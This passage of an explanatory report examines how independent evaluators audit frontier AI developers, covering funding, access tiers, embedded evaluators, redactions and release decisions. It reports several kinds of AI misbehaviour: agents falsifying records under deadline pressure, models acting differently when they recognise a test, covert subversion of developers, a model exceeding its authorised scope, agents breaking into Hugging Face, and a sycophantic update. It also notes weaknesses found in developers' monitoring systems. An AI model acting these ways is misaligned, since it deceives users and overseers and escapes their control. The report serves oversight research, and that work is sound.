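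The accuracy bonus is much harder to copy. In Gujarat, both parties measured the same chemicals by the same procedure, so a consistent gap between their results meant that one was wrong. Two tests of behaviour under pressure can differ, as the insurer's reports did, without either being wrong. Paying an evaluator to agree with a second team would reward it for copying that team's methods, and could penalise it for finding a failure that everyone else had missed. A bonus might work for narrow tasks such as scoring a fixed set of transcripts, provided people had agreed on the right scores.

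Random assignment needs enough interchangeable auditors. Between 34 and 42 firms audited the Gujarat plants each year. The head of Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent checks on AI companies, told NPR that a few dozen organisations evaluate AI worldwide, and these tend to specialise. Brundage and colleagues note that Apollo Research mainly tests for deception and SecureBio for biological risks. An evaluator would therefore have to be drawn from the few organisations able to test the behaviour in question. Duflo and colleagues also suggest longer assignments when an auditor must first spend time learning the client's business, as an evaluator of a large AI developer surely must.

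Gujarat also had a numerical limit for each pollutant and a regulator that could have a plant's electricity cut off, and no independent evaluator can supply either. There is no equivalent limit on how often an office agent may falsify a record.

### Kinds of independence

An evaluator can be independent in some ways but not others. *Financial independence* means that its income does not depend on the company it assesses. *Organisational independence* means that the company does not own it or direct its staff. *Editorial independence* means that it decides what to publish. *Freedom from future employment* means that its staff have no prospect of a job at the company, since that prospect might make them lenient.

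METR is unusually independent financially. Most of its money comes from donors, including foundations and the UK's AI Security Institute, and a small part from a contract with the European AI Office. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones. According to its *Featured Research*, it also refuses payment for assessing the risks of their models. It does accept free use of the models, which would otherwise be a significant expense.

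NPR reported that METR has disclosed that this free use, together with its work on unreleased models, gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. METR also shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some people on the project had close personal relationships with company employees. Although METR refuses money, critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

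A measurer can be independent of a developer in some ways but not others. OpenAI did not fund METR's work on its GPT-5 report, but it reviewed the report for confidentiality and accuracy before METR published it. In November 2026, Apollo Research announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, which brings them much closer to the company than an ordinary contract would. But Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls it essential that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of the work.

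Career ties are the hardest to avoid, because developers often want to hire the people who can test these models well. METR's founder, posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as elizabethbarnes, wrote that METR competes directly with AI companies for staff. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that anyone with the necessary expertise has probably crossed paths with the companies. Koivula and Tlaie note that a developer's former employees may also hold shares in it that they cannot sell for some time.

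Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction, and the protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provide for them. A long ban would hurt a field that probably had only a few hundred full-time staff at the start of 2026, by Brundage and colleagues' estimate. It seems more sensible to publish these ties and keep anyone with shares in a developer, or a pending job offer from it, off assessments of its models.

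### Who selects and who pays

In its November 2025 account, OpenAI says it offers compensation to all its outside assessors, either by paying them directly or by covering the cost of using its models. Some decline, and no payment depends on the results.

That last rule, which the researchers also asked for in their letter of September 2026, removes the crudest conflict of interest but not the assessor's interest in winning the next contract. An evaluator that receives the same fee whatever it finds may still expect fewer invitations if it finds too many problems. Even METR, which takes no fee, needs the companies' cooperation to test an unreleased model. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may feel implicit pressure to soften their conclusions for this reason.

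| Arrangement | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contract, as between Anthropic and Accenture | Developer | Developer | The evaluator wants the next contract |
| Donor funding, as at METR | Developer and evaluator, by agreement | Donors | The developer can refuse access |
| Voluntary pool | The fund | Developers jointly | A developer can leave |
| Compulsory levy | A body named in law | Developers, as the law requires | It needs legislation, and the industry may gain influence over the body |
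| State funding | A public body | Taxpayers | A government may favour its own country's companies or cut the budget |

Koivula and Tlaie have made the most specific proposal for a pool. Each leading company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimate at roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would select and pay the assessors and rotate them after a set period. Rotation alone may not be enough, since Gujarat's rotation rule did little good while plants could still choose the next auditor.

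Anthropic says that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources, and that it is paying Accenture directly because the work is urgent. Brundage and colleagues also consider payment by insurers or business customers, but don't recommend any funding arrangement because so little evidence exists.

The Gujarat results support taking both the choice of auditor and the payment away from the audited company. They do not show that changing only who pays would help, and the researchers' reasoning about auditors' reputations for leniency suggests that it might not help much. In November 2026 OpenAI chose Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to work inside the company as evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, called them credible partners and gave OpenAI credit for acting voluntarily. Because the arrangement is voluntary, no one could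 force OpenAI to choose equally credible evaluators next time.

### Whether outsiders can measure well enough

Insiders have advantages over outside testers. They know how they trained the model and where earlier versions went wrong, and they can start testing during training. SecureBio, by contrast, had four working days to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Insiders can also fix the problems they find, which usually helps the eventual customer more than publishing them would. NTIA concluded in 2024 that internal evaluations were more mature and robust than independent ones, although it thought self-assessment was unlikely to be enough.

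Some tests are also impractical for outsiders. To find out how dangerous a malicious user could make gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI trained it towards harmful abilities before releasing it. This took equipment and expertise that few organisations outside the major developers have. OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results rather than repeat the work, and changed the procedure in response to their comments. This arrangement was sensible, but the reviewers could only judge the material that OpenAI gave them. OpenAI also has an interest in concluding that outsiders need not run the tests.

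Behaviour under pressure is easier to test from outside, because a researcher can give an ordinary commercial model a deadline and a rule without knowing how the developer trained it. Petrova and Burden did this in their conversation tests. Early access is the main thing outsiders lack, and the developer could give it to them.

An approver that relies on insiders still has to understand what they are measuring. The US Federal Aviation Administration lets employees of aircraft manufacturers do much of the certification work on its behalf, because they know the aircraft best. For the 737 MAX, it delegated to Boeing much of the work on MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a pilot's command. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, and key officials at the agency did not learn the full extent of the change. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346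 people. The narrow lesson for AI is that an approver that delegates the measuring must keep enough expertise of its own to notice when the system has changed since the assessment.

The developer could reasonably do most of the testing, since it can start early and fix faults. An outside body that the developer did not choose would then repeat a random share of those tests and add some of its own. The insurer has no such arrangement to rely on, but it can ask whether the developer registered its 1,000 runs in advance and how many other runs it made. It can also ask who chose the outside evaluator and what else that evaluator sells to the developer. If the developer can produce a registered plan and a complete record, and the evaluator can produce neither, the insurer may have more reason to trust the developer's report.

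## What an outside evaluator must be able to see and publish

An honest, well-paid evaluator with no conflicts of interest can still conclude little without enough access to the model. Suppose the insurer's outside evaluator ran its 600 simulations on the version any customer can buy because the developer offered nothing else. Its count of 18 false records is sound, but the evaluator cannot explain why they occurred or say whether next month's version will do the same. The evaluator can be only as confident in its findings as its access allows, and the insurer can share that confidence only as far as the evaluator is free to publish.

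### Why little access gives weak assurance

An evaluator that has only the finished model can count how often the model falsifies a record. It cannot see whether the developer trained the model on similar scenarios. If so, a low rate might not carry over to situations the training left out. The evaluator also has to take the developer's word that customers will get the same version. It may also lack the model's full written reasoning, which could help show whether the model invented a repairer's confirmation to meet the deadline, misread an email, or recognised the test.

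Evaluators faced this problem early. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a caveat about tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), from which METR later split off. The caveat was that ARC would have to test the final version and do some further training of its own to judge the launched model's risky capabilities reliably.

The developer's records of the model's use may be the most valuable evidence that an outsider can't see. Suppose a model has no failures in an evaluator's 600 simulations. By the rule of three, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.5 per cent, or 1 in 200. Now suppose the developer's staff have used the model for 300,000 real tasks with deadlines, and monitoring software that catches half of all false records has found none. The upper limit falls to 3/(0.5 × 300,000), or 1 in 50,000, and because the tasks were real, the model can't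 have been responding to signs of a test. But if the software catches only one false record in 100, the limit is 1 in 1,000. The evaluator therefore needs the records and enough access to test the monitoring.

Evaluators have already done some work of this kind, using tests that no ordinary customer could have run. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems for AI agents, and reported several new weaknesses in March 2026. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee reported a similar result after three weeks of testing OpenAI's monitoring.

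Developers have reason to be cautious, however. Competitors want to know how a company trains its models, and some of that information could help people misuse them. Information can also leak from an evaluator. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its infrastructure, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) warns staff about less obvious leaks, such as a revealing meeting name on a room-booking display or a forecast on a public prediction market. Staff may not comment on AI companies using non-public information, and even confirming that METR lacks access to something counts as a slip. These rules make it easier for a company to give METR access, but they also mean the public cannot take an evaluator's silence about a company as a good sign.

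### Four levels of assurance

Since evaluators have such different access, readers need to know how much confidence an audit justifies. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to show this. An auditor at a low level relies heavily on information from the company and can mostly describe the properties of one system. At higher levels, the auditor takes less for granted and examines the company's other systems, its procedures and how it makes safety decisions. An auditor may need information about a model's internal workings, the training process and the allocation of computing power, as well as records of decisions and interviews with staff.

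In January 2026, AAL-1 was the highest level that existing audits reached. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI, which they define as models and systems no more than a year behind the best. An auditor at this level could establish that one version of the insurer's model falsified a record in 3 per cent of runs of certain scenarios, but would still have to rely on the developer to say which version it had supplied and how it had trained it.

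AAL-2 is the proposed near-term goal for the leading companies. It gives auditors more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the company more broadly. For behaviour under pressure, an auditor with that access could check the developer's 1,000 simulations against its computing records and look for runs the developer left out. The auditor could also find out whether a bad result reaches the person who approves the release.

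At AAL-3 the auditor would accept even fewer of the company's assurances without checking them. For example, it might examine how AI agents behave in the developer's own offices, where they face deadlines and targets that customers never see.

An AAL-4 audit could rule out materially significant deception by the company. In the insurer's case, this would mean the developer had not given the evaluator a specially well-behaved version of the model or hidden a batch of bad runs. The audit would not show that the model never falsifies records, because even an auditor with perfect access has to estimate a rare failure rate from a limited number of runs.

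Brundage and colleagues judged that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and called for research and pilots to make them so. So in early 2026 even a fully cooperative developer could not have bought an audit that ruled out dishonesty on the developer's part.

An audit's findings can soon go out of date, so Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to use automated monitoring for things that change quickly and occasional deep reviews for things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture. They want extra reviews after a major release or serious incident.

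### METR's pilot with four companies

In February 2026 METR began a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. METR published the results in May, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the procedure in unusual detail.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how quickly its AI was improving. The assessment covered February 16 to March 16. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved the non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. The companies received a draft one week before publication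 but had no right to approve it.

METR assessed the companies rather than particular products and did not tie the work to any release. This suits risks that begin before a product exists, but it also meant the report described the situation about two months before publication.

Near the top of the report, METR states that the companies made no redactions important to its conclusions other than those it notes. This is useful because readers otherwise can't tell what is missing. But METR decided which redactions were important enough to mention. It acknowledges that this judgment was subjective, and that the companies removed some interesting supporting details without any note in the text.

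METR made further concessions to get the companies to take part. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could have withdrawn without public notice, so a reader who sees four names cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and left. If companies tended to leave after bad findings, the published group would look safer than the group that started. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability, but it stands by its conclusions.

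These compromises were reasonable for a pilot with no established practice to follow. But a buyer choosing between two suppliers wants the comparison that METR avoided.

### METR inside Anthropic

On September 12, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators much closer access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow the improvement of their models, and Anthropic pledged to embed independent evaluators with employee-level access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge for his company.

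The pledges did not specify who would control publication. In October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets (*Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, carried by CNA). A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had become more open during the negotiations. On October 14, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and disclose any limits on access and any redactions.

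Anthropic announced its arrangement the next day. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic's staff may share information with the six as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the risk that a model does not do what its developer intends. Staff may not share customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture.

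METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. CNA's earlier *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* gives customer data, privileged information and some architectural details as examples. METR may publicly say whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was redacted.

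METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic has set up three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest, including SecureBio | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Middle | More information | No approval needed; the evaluator may publicly challenge redactions |
| Highest, METR only | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the middle tier |

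SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards.

According to Infobae, Anthropic says that evaluators of leading models need expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish without prior restriction. An evaluator in the lowest tier lacks that freedom. Its work may still help Anthropic find faults, but readers should treat its published results more like company documents, since Anthropic could have withheld them.

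Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that banks get whole teams of examiners, and that six people would struggle to keep up with the documents. Krell's firm sells security services, but his point about workload is fair. A bigger difference, which he does not raise, is that METR works at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it, not because a regulator sent it.

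### OpenAI's four agreements

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The company called them a first phase and said they also supported its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government.

Apollo has the assignment closest to the subject of behaviour under pressure. Mowshowitz quotes the four claims that its six staff will assess during their four months at the company:

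- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion, meaning covert action against their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not draw such behaviour out.
- Models have not attempted it during OpenAI's internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The other assignments are also specific. According to ITPro, METR will carry out two assessments, covering alignment and monitoring, that focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI uses in the later stages of training. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models while OpenAI trains them. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but it will also publish them.

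OpenAI says each evaluator gets what its assessment needs from a list that includes saved versions of models, source code, training and test data, monitoring systems, technical documents and conversations with the responsible researchers. This is far more than a customer gets. With this access, Apollo can test its claim about internal use against real records.

The insurer's problem could still fall outside all of this. An agent that writes a false note to meet a target is not necessarily acting against its developer, and perhaps nobody at OpenAI uses it for work like handling a household claim. All four of Apollo's claims could therefore be true of a model that falsifies records on the last day of the month.

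Apollo will publish its methods, conclusions and limitations in two reports, one on training incentives and one on the remaining questions. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

An additional rule lets Apollo publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule sensibly keeps rumours out of the reports. But an employee's warning is most useful when no document records it, and Apollo could then publish it only if OpenAI confirmed it.

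### The critics and OpenAI's replies

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, gave the main objections in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said the evaluators had very narrow scopes, only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none had access to OpenAI's internal Slack, its staff messaging service. Apollo's staff may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

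This matters because an evaluator can't ask about a problem it has never heard of. In Von Arx's words, employees "help you find your blind spots". In 2025, for example, the OpenAI testers thought that a model "felt" slightly off. Their doubts might have come up in a chat between colleagues but would not have appeared in a prepared set of test results. An employee with such a doubt may also keep quiet if talking to an evaluator means the company hears about it first.

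OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that it will share what it learns. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can request an official statement about something they learned informally.

The reply about employees answers part of the objection. An evaluator who knows whom to speak to can ask for that person, but the reply does less for an employee who wants to raise something unprompted and in private. It is also fair to object to opening all internal messages to outsiders, since the messages could contain customers' information or legal advice, and staff may write less frankly if they know evaluators are reading. A company could meet most of these concerns by excluding certain channels.

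The claim that no standards exist is weaker. Two months earlier, the researchers' open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), had proposed some. The letter also points to an existing set of terms, AEF-1, and cites METR's report on the four companies, including OpenAI, as an early example of its use. OpenAI is right that the industry has no settled rules, since nobody has to follow these documents, but a published minimum was already available as a starting point.

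### The terms compared

The Forum sets five conditions. Companies should choose independent evaluators that keep full editorial control. They should embed several organisations with different expertise. The evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access, and able to communicate directly with the company's board. The company should not be able to retaliate against them, whether by suing them or by leaving them without funds. The evaluators should have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees who do comparable work.

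The table sets the main conditions on access and publication beside the most detailed terms at each company.

| Term | AI Evaluator Forum's minimum | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Several organisations across the main risks | Six METR staff; other evaluators have less access | Six Apollo staff for four months; three other organisations have their own assignments |
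| Scope | AI systems, serious incidents and company practices | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Four claims about covert action against the developer |
| Access | Equal to that of senior staff who assess similar risks | Roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models, data, records and systems |
| Exclusions | Sensitive data of customers and other third parties | Customer data, privileged information, model architecture | Internal Slack, according to Von Arx |
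| Staff contact | Candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff | As with a colleague, outside the excluded subjects | Approved staff; OpenAI must be involved before substantive talks with others |
| Publication | Full editorial control | No veto by Anthropic | Two reports; OpenAI must confirm what staff say unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| Redactions | Time-limited, and only for critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property | Narrow categories defined in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
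| Right to comment on redactions | Evaluators should be open about the terms of their work | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes close to the employee-level access Anthropic pledged. On a strict reading, it falls short of the Forum's minimum, because it withholds model architecture and the Forum allows exceptions only for the data of customers and other third parties. This probably matters little for behaviour under pressure, which evaluators can study without knowing how a model's components fit together. It could matter more for explaining why one model improved faster than another.

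OpenAI's terms do not match Altman's pledge. An employee who needed permission to talk to most colleagues and could not read the company's messages would not call that normal access. Mowshowitz reaches the same conclusion. OpenAI does better than Anthropic on one of the Forum's conditions, because it has embedded four specialised organisations at once, while Anthropic gives only METR its highest level of access.

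METR now works inside both companies, so its staff may be the best placed of any outsiders to compare them, but their own confidentiality rules limit what they can say. The public will have to judge from the reports, which depend on what each company lets METR publish.

### What a redaction hides

Some redactions remove details that a conclusion doesn't depend on, while others remove the evidence for it, so that readers have to trust the evaluator. A company may have a good reason for either kind, so it isn't enough to ask only whether a redaction was justified.

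METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 contains harmless redactions. Lucas Sato of METR listed them in a comment on the forum LessWrong: further details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background about an interim report. He wrote that none of them affected METR's conclusions. Readers have to take his word for that, but they can still follow the published argument from evidence to conclusion.

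METR's work at Anthropic was a much harder case. On November 5, 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examines how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research and development. METR's staff had studied the question from August 12 to October 29, using interviews and internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times for the true figure.

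Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. METR said the public therefore had to rely on its judgment more than was ideal. The redactions also limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR did its best to mark the gaps, and a German translation of the report, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, mentions a table showing which important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

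Readers can still check some of the report. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR refers to the unreleased models by codenames that differ from Anthropic's internal ones, but readers don't need the real names, because the trend is the same whatever the models are called.

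The conclusion about the future, by contrast, is hard for outsiders to check. METR said it had seen no evidence of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It also said that it was not confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the work. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of those obstacles. A researcher who suspects that METR overlooked one therefore has no analysis to examine, even though METR's doubts make a check especially worthwhile.

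Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the evidence was commercially sensitive and that publishing it could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk that concerned METR.

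That argument is plausible but hard to test, because only people who have seen the evidence know how useful it would be to a competitor. It also favours Anthropic's commercial interest. The Forum's conditions allow redactions to protect critical interests in intellectual property and public safety, so a company could follow them and still remove the evidence for a report's most important conclusion.

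According to McCandlish, this assessment began well before evaluators were embedded and is separate from that arrangement. METR did the work under terms that let Anthropic redact anything non-public. The October arrangement limits redactions to narrow categories, so the November report does not show how Anthropic will behave under the newer terms. A better test will come when METR's embedded team wants to publish something that Anthropic would prefer to keep private.

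When evidence has to stay secret, someone other than the original evaluator can still check it. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and publishing a shorter version. A second evaluator with the same access could also examine the evidence and say publicly whether it agrees. Readers still could not check the conclusion themselves, but they would no longer have to rely on one organisation's judgment.

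An evaluator can at least check a company's redactions if it sees the document with and without them. METR (2025) received both versions for its review of an Anthropic risk report. A report with no redactions of its own can still rest on evidence that readers never see, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of how much readers can verify. For example, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on an internal draft and on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

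The insurer may face the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose its outside evaluator hides the exact wording of its 30 scenarios so that developers cannot train their models to pass them. The insurer can still see that the model falsified a record in 18 of 600 runs and can calculate the interval. If the evaluator instead hides the counts and reports only that false records were "rare", the insurer cannot tell whether the rate is 3 per cent or 0.3 per cent. With 2,000 late claims a year, those rates would produce about 60 or about 6 false notes. The developer may have a commercial reason to keep the counts from the public, but the insurer should ask to see them under a confidentiality agreement before it approves the agent.

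## The developer's own tests and its decision to release

Someone at the developer decides to release the model before the insurer receives any report. The insurer has no say in that decision and probably doesn't know whether anyone objected. But the largest developers publish their procedures, so the insurer can learn a good deal about who had the power to stop the release.

### From test to decision

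OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the steps in the most detail. In May 2026, the company still called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Before testing, staff decide which scores would suggest that a model has crossed a danger threshold. They then run automated tests on each covered model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, which can ask for deeper testing, such as having human experts attack the model.

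If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report on the ways severe harm could occur, how well the protections work and what risk remains. The group then recommends releasing the model, testing it further or strengthening the protections. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the decision and accepts the remaining risk. A board committee can review the decision, and the board may reverse it.

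The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* centres on a Risk Report that covers all the company's public models and some internal ones. Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the report, then collect criticism from colleagues and usually from trusted outsiders. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report and any release plans that depend on it. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can elect board members, only after giving their approval.

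Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and can release new models between reports. If one of those models is significantly more capable, the company publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks.

Google DeepMind has published less about who does what. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out protocols for severe risks, and Google (2026) names a Launch Review forum that approves model releases. According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, a council led by two senior executives also evaluates projects against the company's AI principles and advises the teams. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the framework's new governance section as thin and too reliant on internal judgment.

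| Job | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the model | Staff; outsiders if OpenAI wants deeper tests | Staff; outsiders where appropriate | Staff; outsiders where required or appropriate |
| Write the report | Staff | Internal experts | Google DeepMind publishes safety reports |
| Review and recommend | Safety Advisory Group | Colleagues, and usually outside experts | Responsibility and Safety Council advises teams |
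| Decide | Chief executive or a designated person | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Launch Review forum |
| Oversee the decision | Board may reverse it | Board and Trust learn of it afterwards, but in one case must approve it | A council of senior managers and Alphabet directors complements the launch reviews |

### Advice, delay and refusal

A reviewer with a *right to advise* can object, but the person deciding may go ahead anyway. A reviewer with a *right to delay* can hold up a release until a specific event, such as the end of a further test. A reviewer with a *right to refuse* can stop the release altogether.

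OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can advise the company's leaders and request more tests. It cannot force a delay, because the leaders may decide without it, and the framework states that the group cannot "filibuster". The group does have the final say on whether the framework applies to a borderline model. OpenAI's board can refuse a release, but the procedure does not require the chief executive to wait for the board before releasing a model.

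Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is in a stronger position. The officer and the chief executive must both approve a launch, so on a plain reading either can refuse. The policy has no rule for disagreements between them, and an employee would need some courage to block a launch that the chief executive wants.

Anthropic's board and the Trust normally have no formal say over a release under this policy. They can veto one when the case for it depends heavily on *marginal risk*, the argument that a model adds little danger because competitors' models are already dangerous. A veto makes sense here because executives under commercial pressure will find that argument particularly attractive.

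Outside reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports can only advise. They receive a report after the chief executive has approved it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Anthropic must get a full outside review only if it has significantly redacted a report on a "highly capable" model, which GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes as a very high bar. The Trust has also been able to demand a review since April 2026.

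Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum can presumably refuse a release, since it approves them. Its Responsibility and Safety Council has an advisory role.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives any reviewer a simple right to delay a release, although this may be the most useful right for dealing with problems of behaviour. A tester who has a bad feeling about a model can rarely justify cancelling its release, but could easily justify another week of tests.

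### Two decisions at OpenAI

OpenAI published a revision of its framework on April 15, 2025, and nine days later began rolling out the sycophantic update to GPT-4o. The framework could hardly have stopped the update, because it deals with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The revision also removed the risks of AI persuasion from the framework because they did not fit that definition.

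The decision therefore depended on OpenAI's ordinary launch process. According to OpenAI's account, the expert testers who had doubts about the model could only advise. If one of them had been able to insist on a short delay, OpenAI could have used it to build the missing test for sycophancy. The company later promised to block launches on qualitative warnings, which would give such doubts more weight.

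OpenAI made the opposite decision in September 2026, when it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The insurer's claims agent would fail in the same way if it closed a claim without authority.

The tests of GPT-6.1 Astra measured the behaviour that worried OpenAI, and the company acted on the result. But OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, which reminded the company of the harm such behaviour could do, so it is hard to know how much the test result achieved by itself. The 2025 framework has no numerical limit on how often a model may exceed its authority, so someone at OpenAI had to judge whether the result was bad enough to act on. The result persuaded the company's leaders but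 did not oblige them to act, and they could judge a similar result differently when they feel less at risk.

### Making a result binding

A test result binds a release decision if someone sets the limit before the test and the person who wants the release cannot waive it alone. For example, a developer might promise not to sell a model for office work unless tests rule out that it creates false records in 1 per cent or more of runs under deadline pressure. That would take at least 300 independent runs with no failures.

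That test would also block many good models. A model with a true failure rate of 0.3 per cent is well within the limit, but its chance of getting through 300 runs without a failure is 0.997³⁰⁰, or about 41 per cent. If the rule holds back more than half of such models, executives will soon look for a way around it.

A larger test makes the rule less likely to reject a good model. In 1,000 runs, the developer can allow up to four failures and still rule out a failure rate of 1 per cent. The good model now passes about 82 per cent of the time, while a model exactly at the limit passes about 3 per cent of the time. A developer that wants a binding rule therefore has to do enough runs to make it fair.

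OpenAI prefers a looser approach. The scores it sets in advance indicate only that a model may have crossed a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group then considers all the evidence, including how reliable the tests were. This lets the group discount a broken test, but under pressure it could also explain away a valid one. A developer could keep this flexibility and limit its abuse by allowing the group to waive a failed test only if its reasons are published and the board agrees.

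None of the published limits would directly help the insurer. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document written partly to meet legal requirements, defines severe harm more broadly, to include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. It also covers autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A false note in a claim file is none of these. OpenAI might test for such notes in its ordinary launch process, but the frameworks do not require it to.

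### The three-lines model

Banks and many other large companies separate testing from approval using the *three-lines model*, which the Institute of Internal Auditors promotes. The first line is the operating team, which builds the product and manages its everyday risks. The second line is the risk function, which sets limits, checks the operating team's work and challenges its decisions. The third line is internal audit, which examines whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board so that executives can't suppress its findings.

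In an AI company, the team that trains a model might run 1,000 simulations of office work. Risk staff would repeat some of them and object if the failure rate exceeded the limit. Auditors would later check whether any objection reached the person who approved the release and how that person responded.

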